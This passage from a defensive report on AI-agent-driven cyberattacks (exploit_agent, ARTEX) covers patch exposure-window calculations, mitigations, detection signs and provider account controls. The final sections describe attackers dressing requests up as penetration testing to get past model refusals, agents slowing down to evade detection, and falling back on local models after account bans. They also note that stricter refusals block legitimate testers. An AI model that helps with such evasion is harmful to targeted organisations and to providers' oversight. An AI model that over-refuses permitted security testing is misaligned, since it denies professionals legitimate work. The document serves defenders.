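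### An illustrative calculation of the exposure window

A simple example shows how much faster patching could help. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from exploit_agent.

Suppose an organisation installs all its waiting updates every T days, and a vendor releases a patch at a random point in that cycle. The wait until the next installation is equally likely to be any length from zero to T days. A working exploit appears t days after the patch. If the wait is shorter than t, the organisation patches in time. Otherwise, which happens in (T − t)/T of cases, it is exposed for (T − t)/2 days on average. Multiplying the two gives the average exposure window:

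(T − t)² / (2T), for t below T

If an organisation installs patches every 30 days and an exploit appears one day after each patch is released, it will install 29 out of 30 patches too late, by an average of 14.5 days. Averaged over all patches, it is exposed for about 14 days.

| Patch schedule | Exploit after 1 hour | Exploit after 1 day | Exploit after 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 15.0 days | 14.0 days | 10.4 days |
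| Every 7 days | 3.5 days | 2.6 days | 0.3 days |
| Every day | 0.5 days | None | None |

Mandiant's average time from patch to exploit in 2023 was five days. If attackers cut that to one day, the average time a system is exposed before it is patched grows by about a third for an organisation that patches monthly, but ninefold for one that patches weekly. Faster exploits therefore cause the largest relative increase in exposure for organisations that were already fairly careful.

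The organisation that patches monthly still has the most to gain from a better schedule. Switching to weekly patching would cut its window of exposure by more than 11 days, whereas even instant exploits would add only one day to its current 14. This supports the agencies' approach. But if exploits appear within an hour, even daily patching leaves systems exposed for half a day on average, and defenders need some other protection until they install the patch.

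### What the calculation leaves out

Testing can remove most of the benefit of a fast schedule. If an organisation tests every patch for three days and then installs it in the next daily round, its average window in the one-day example is 2.5 days, almost as long as with weekly patching and no tests.

Updates also fail because a machine may be switched off, run out of disk space or need a restart that nobody performs. If an update fails unnoticed on five of an organisation's 100 servers, the average across all 100 may still look good, even though an attacker needs only one unpatched server to get in.

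The formula also assumes that the patch comes before the exploit. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Mandiant found that the mean time to exploit had fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attacks in Mandiant's data began on average a week before the patch. For a flaw that follows this pattern, the average window is seven days, which no patching schedule can remove, plus half the patch cycle. That makes 22 days with monthly patching and 7.5 with daily patching. exploit_agent's known method, however, could not begin until there was a patch to compare.

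An exposure window gives attackers an opportunity, but they may not use it. A website can run with a known flaw for a year without harm if nobody attacks it, or lose its data within minutes during a campaign like the one against PaperCut. The average window is useful for comparing patch schedules, but it doesn't measure the chance of a break-in.

### Practical measures and their costs

Automatic updates are the most direct defence against exploits built from patches. The NCSC recommends an "update by default" policy with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Computer Weekly reported that organisations that can't update everything at once should start with the systems outsiders can reach.

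The main drawback of automatic updates is that a faulty update can spread as quickly as a good one. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Owners can reduce this risk by updating a few machines first and waiting some hours before updating the rest. Automatic updates don't protect old software that no longer receives patches, and the NCSC wants organisations to replace such software.

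Owners can also make fewer systems reachable from the internet. Roth calls for "defensive minimalism", which means exposing only the functions that people need for their work. He argues that skilled attackers used to save their attention for valuable targets, but agents can examine everybody's forgotten websites and old applications. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) also warns that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals.

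This measure has limits for the kinds of sites that seem to have interested exploit_agent's operator. A newspaper has to keep its website public, but it can restrict the editors' login page to people on a private connection, though this makes remote work clumsier. Defenders also have to find all the forgotten systems first, which may take weeks in a large university.

When a patch can't be installed right away, a temporary filter can block requests that look like the exploit. CISA calls such substitutes compensating controls. Filters are quick to install, but they may block legitimate visitors, and an attacker can rewrite the request until it gets through. The FBI lists rapid changes to failed requests among the signs of an AI-run attack, so a filter may now delay attackers for less time than it once did. CISA also suggests disconnecting the system, as the owners of hundreds of sites did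 during the PHP emergency.

After patching, owners should check whether someone broke in before the patch was applied. A patch closes the hole but doesn't remove a webshell, so an intruder who planted one can still return. Administrators can compare the site's files with a clean copy from the vendor and look for accounts that nobody recognises. If a known attacker's webshell is missing, that doesn't show the site is clean, because a rival attacker may have deleted it. exploit_agent's operator had the tools to do this. Restoring the whole site from a backup is more thorough, but only if the backup predates the break-in.

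These checks need skilled people and good records, which small organisations often lack. CISA advises sending logs to a separate, protected system, where an intruder can't easily erase them, and practising evidence collection before an emergency.

Patching won't stop an intruder who has a valid password. In *FBI ARTEX Alert*, Todd stressed that ARTEX intrusions often relied on trust that organisations had already granted. exploit_agent's operator kept tools for guessing passwords. CISA recommends login checks that resist phishing, while the FBI wants organisations to replace permanent machine credentials with ones that expire quickly and allow only specific tasks. Older programs may not support either, so the change can be expensive.

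### Why the attacks are noisy, and may become quieter

Agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", according to GTIG, which gives defenders an advantage. A careful human intruder may send a few well-chosen requests over several days, while a framework tries many approaches at once and repeats those that fail, leaving a record of most attempts in the target's logs. Riley attributed the noise to "unrestricted autonomous execution", meaning nobody limits what the agents try.

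CISA recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity, security tools that stop working, and unusual outgoing traffic. In some ARTEX attacks, the name that the software sends to websites includes the word "artex". Defenders can easily search for this, but attackers can just as easily change it. The FBI has also seen names that contain reassuring words such as "authorized", so staff shouldn't assume that such traffic comes from a test they have paid for.

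Detecting an attack helps only if someone or something can stop it in time. In its November alert, the FBI described intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and warned that this left little time for a coordinated response. In another case it described, security software on the victim's machines blocked an attempt to spread to the servers that control the network. Such software can act without waiting for an analyst. The attackers had looked for machines without it, which is a good reason to install it on every machine.

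Matthews reported that Google expects the attacks to become harder to detect. Better models should make fewer failed attempts, and operators can tell their agents to work more slowly. An attacker loses little by slowing down on one target if the agents can work on a thousand others in the meantime. Attackers who rely on n-days can't slow down as much, because more owners install the patch every day. They may therefore stay easy to detect for longer than spies who log in with stolen passwords.

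### What model providers can do about misused accounts

exploit_agent's configuration file had a place for API keys. Any working keys that Google found there could have helped the makers of the frontier models identify the accounts, shut them down and search their records for related activity. The press accounts don't mention whether this happened.

Closing an account works best when the attacker can't easily get another. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that used Gemini, but The Next Web reported that its operators could replace its API keys and relay servers while it was running. The NCSC has also pointed to illegal resellers of model access. Some accounts that attackers use belong to innocent customers, and in the worst cases Google described, the fraudulent charges reached $1 million. Spending limits and alerts for sudden jumps in use would protect those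 customers as well as the attackers' targets.

Stricter refusals can also block professional testers, who may send a model the same requests as criminals. Attackers exploit this overlap by presenting their work as penetration testing. The most common models on attacker-controlled ARTEX installations were from DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family, which according to the FBI had no observable guardrails against such requests.

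These safeguards don't apply to locally hosted models, and the models' makers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Customers can use DeepSeek's models through the company's servers or run their own copies.

ARTEX shows how hard it is to withdraw software after publication. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that ARTEX's developer took it off the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet.

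exploit_agent was connected to both kinds of model, so its operator could presumably have switched to the local ones if every frontier company had closed its accounts. How much that would have hindered the attacks depends on how much worse the local models were at writing exploits.
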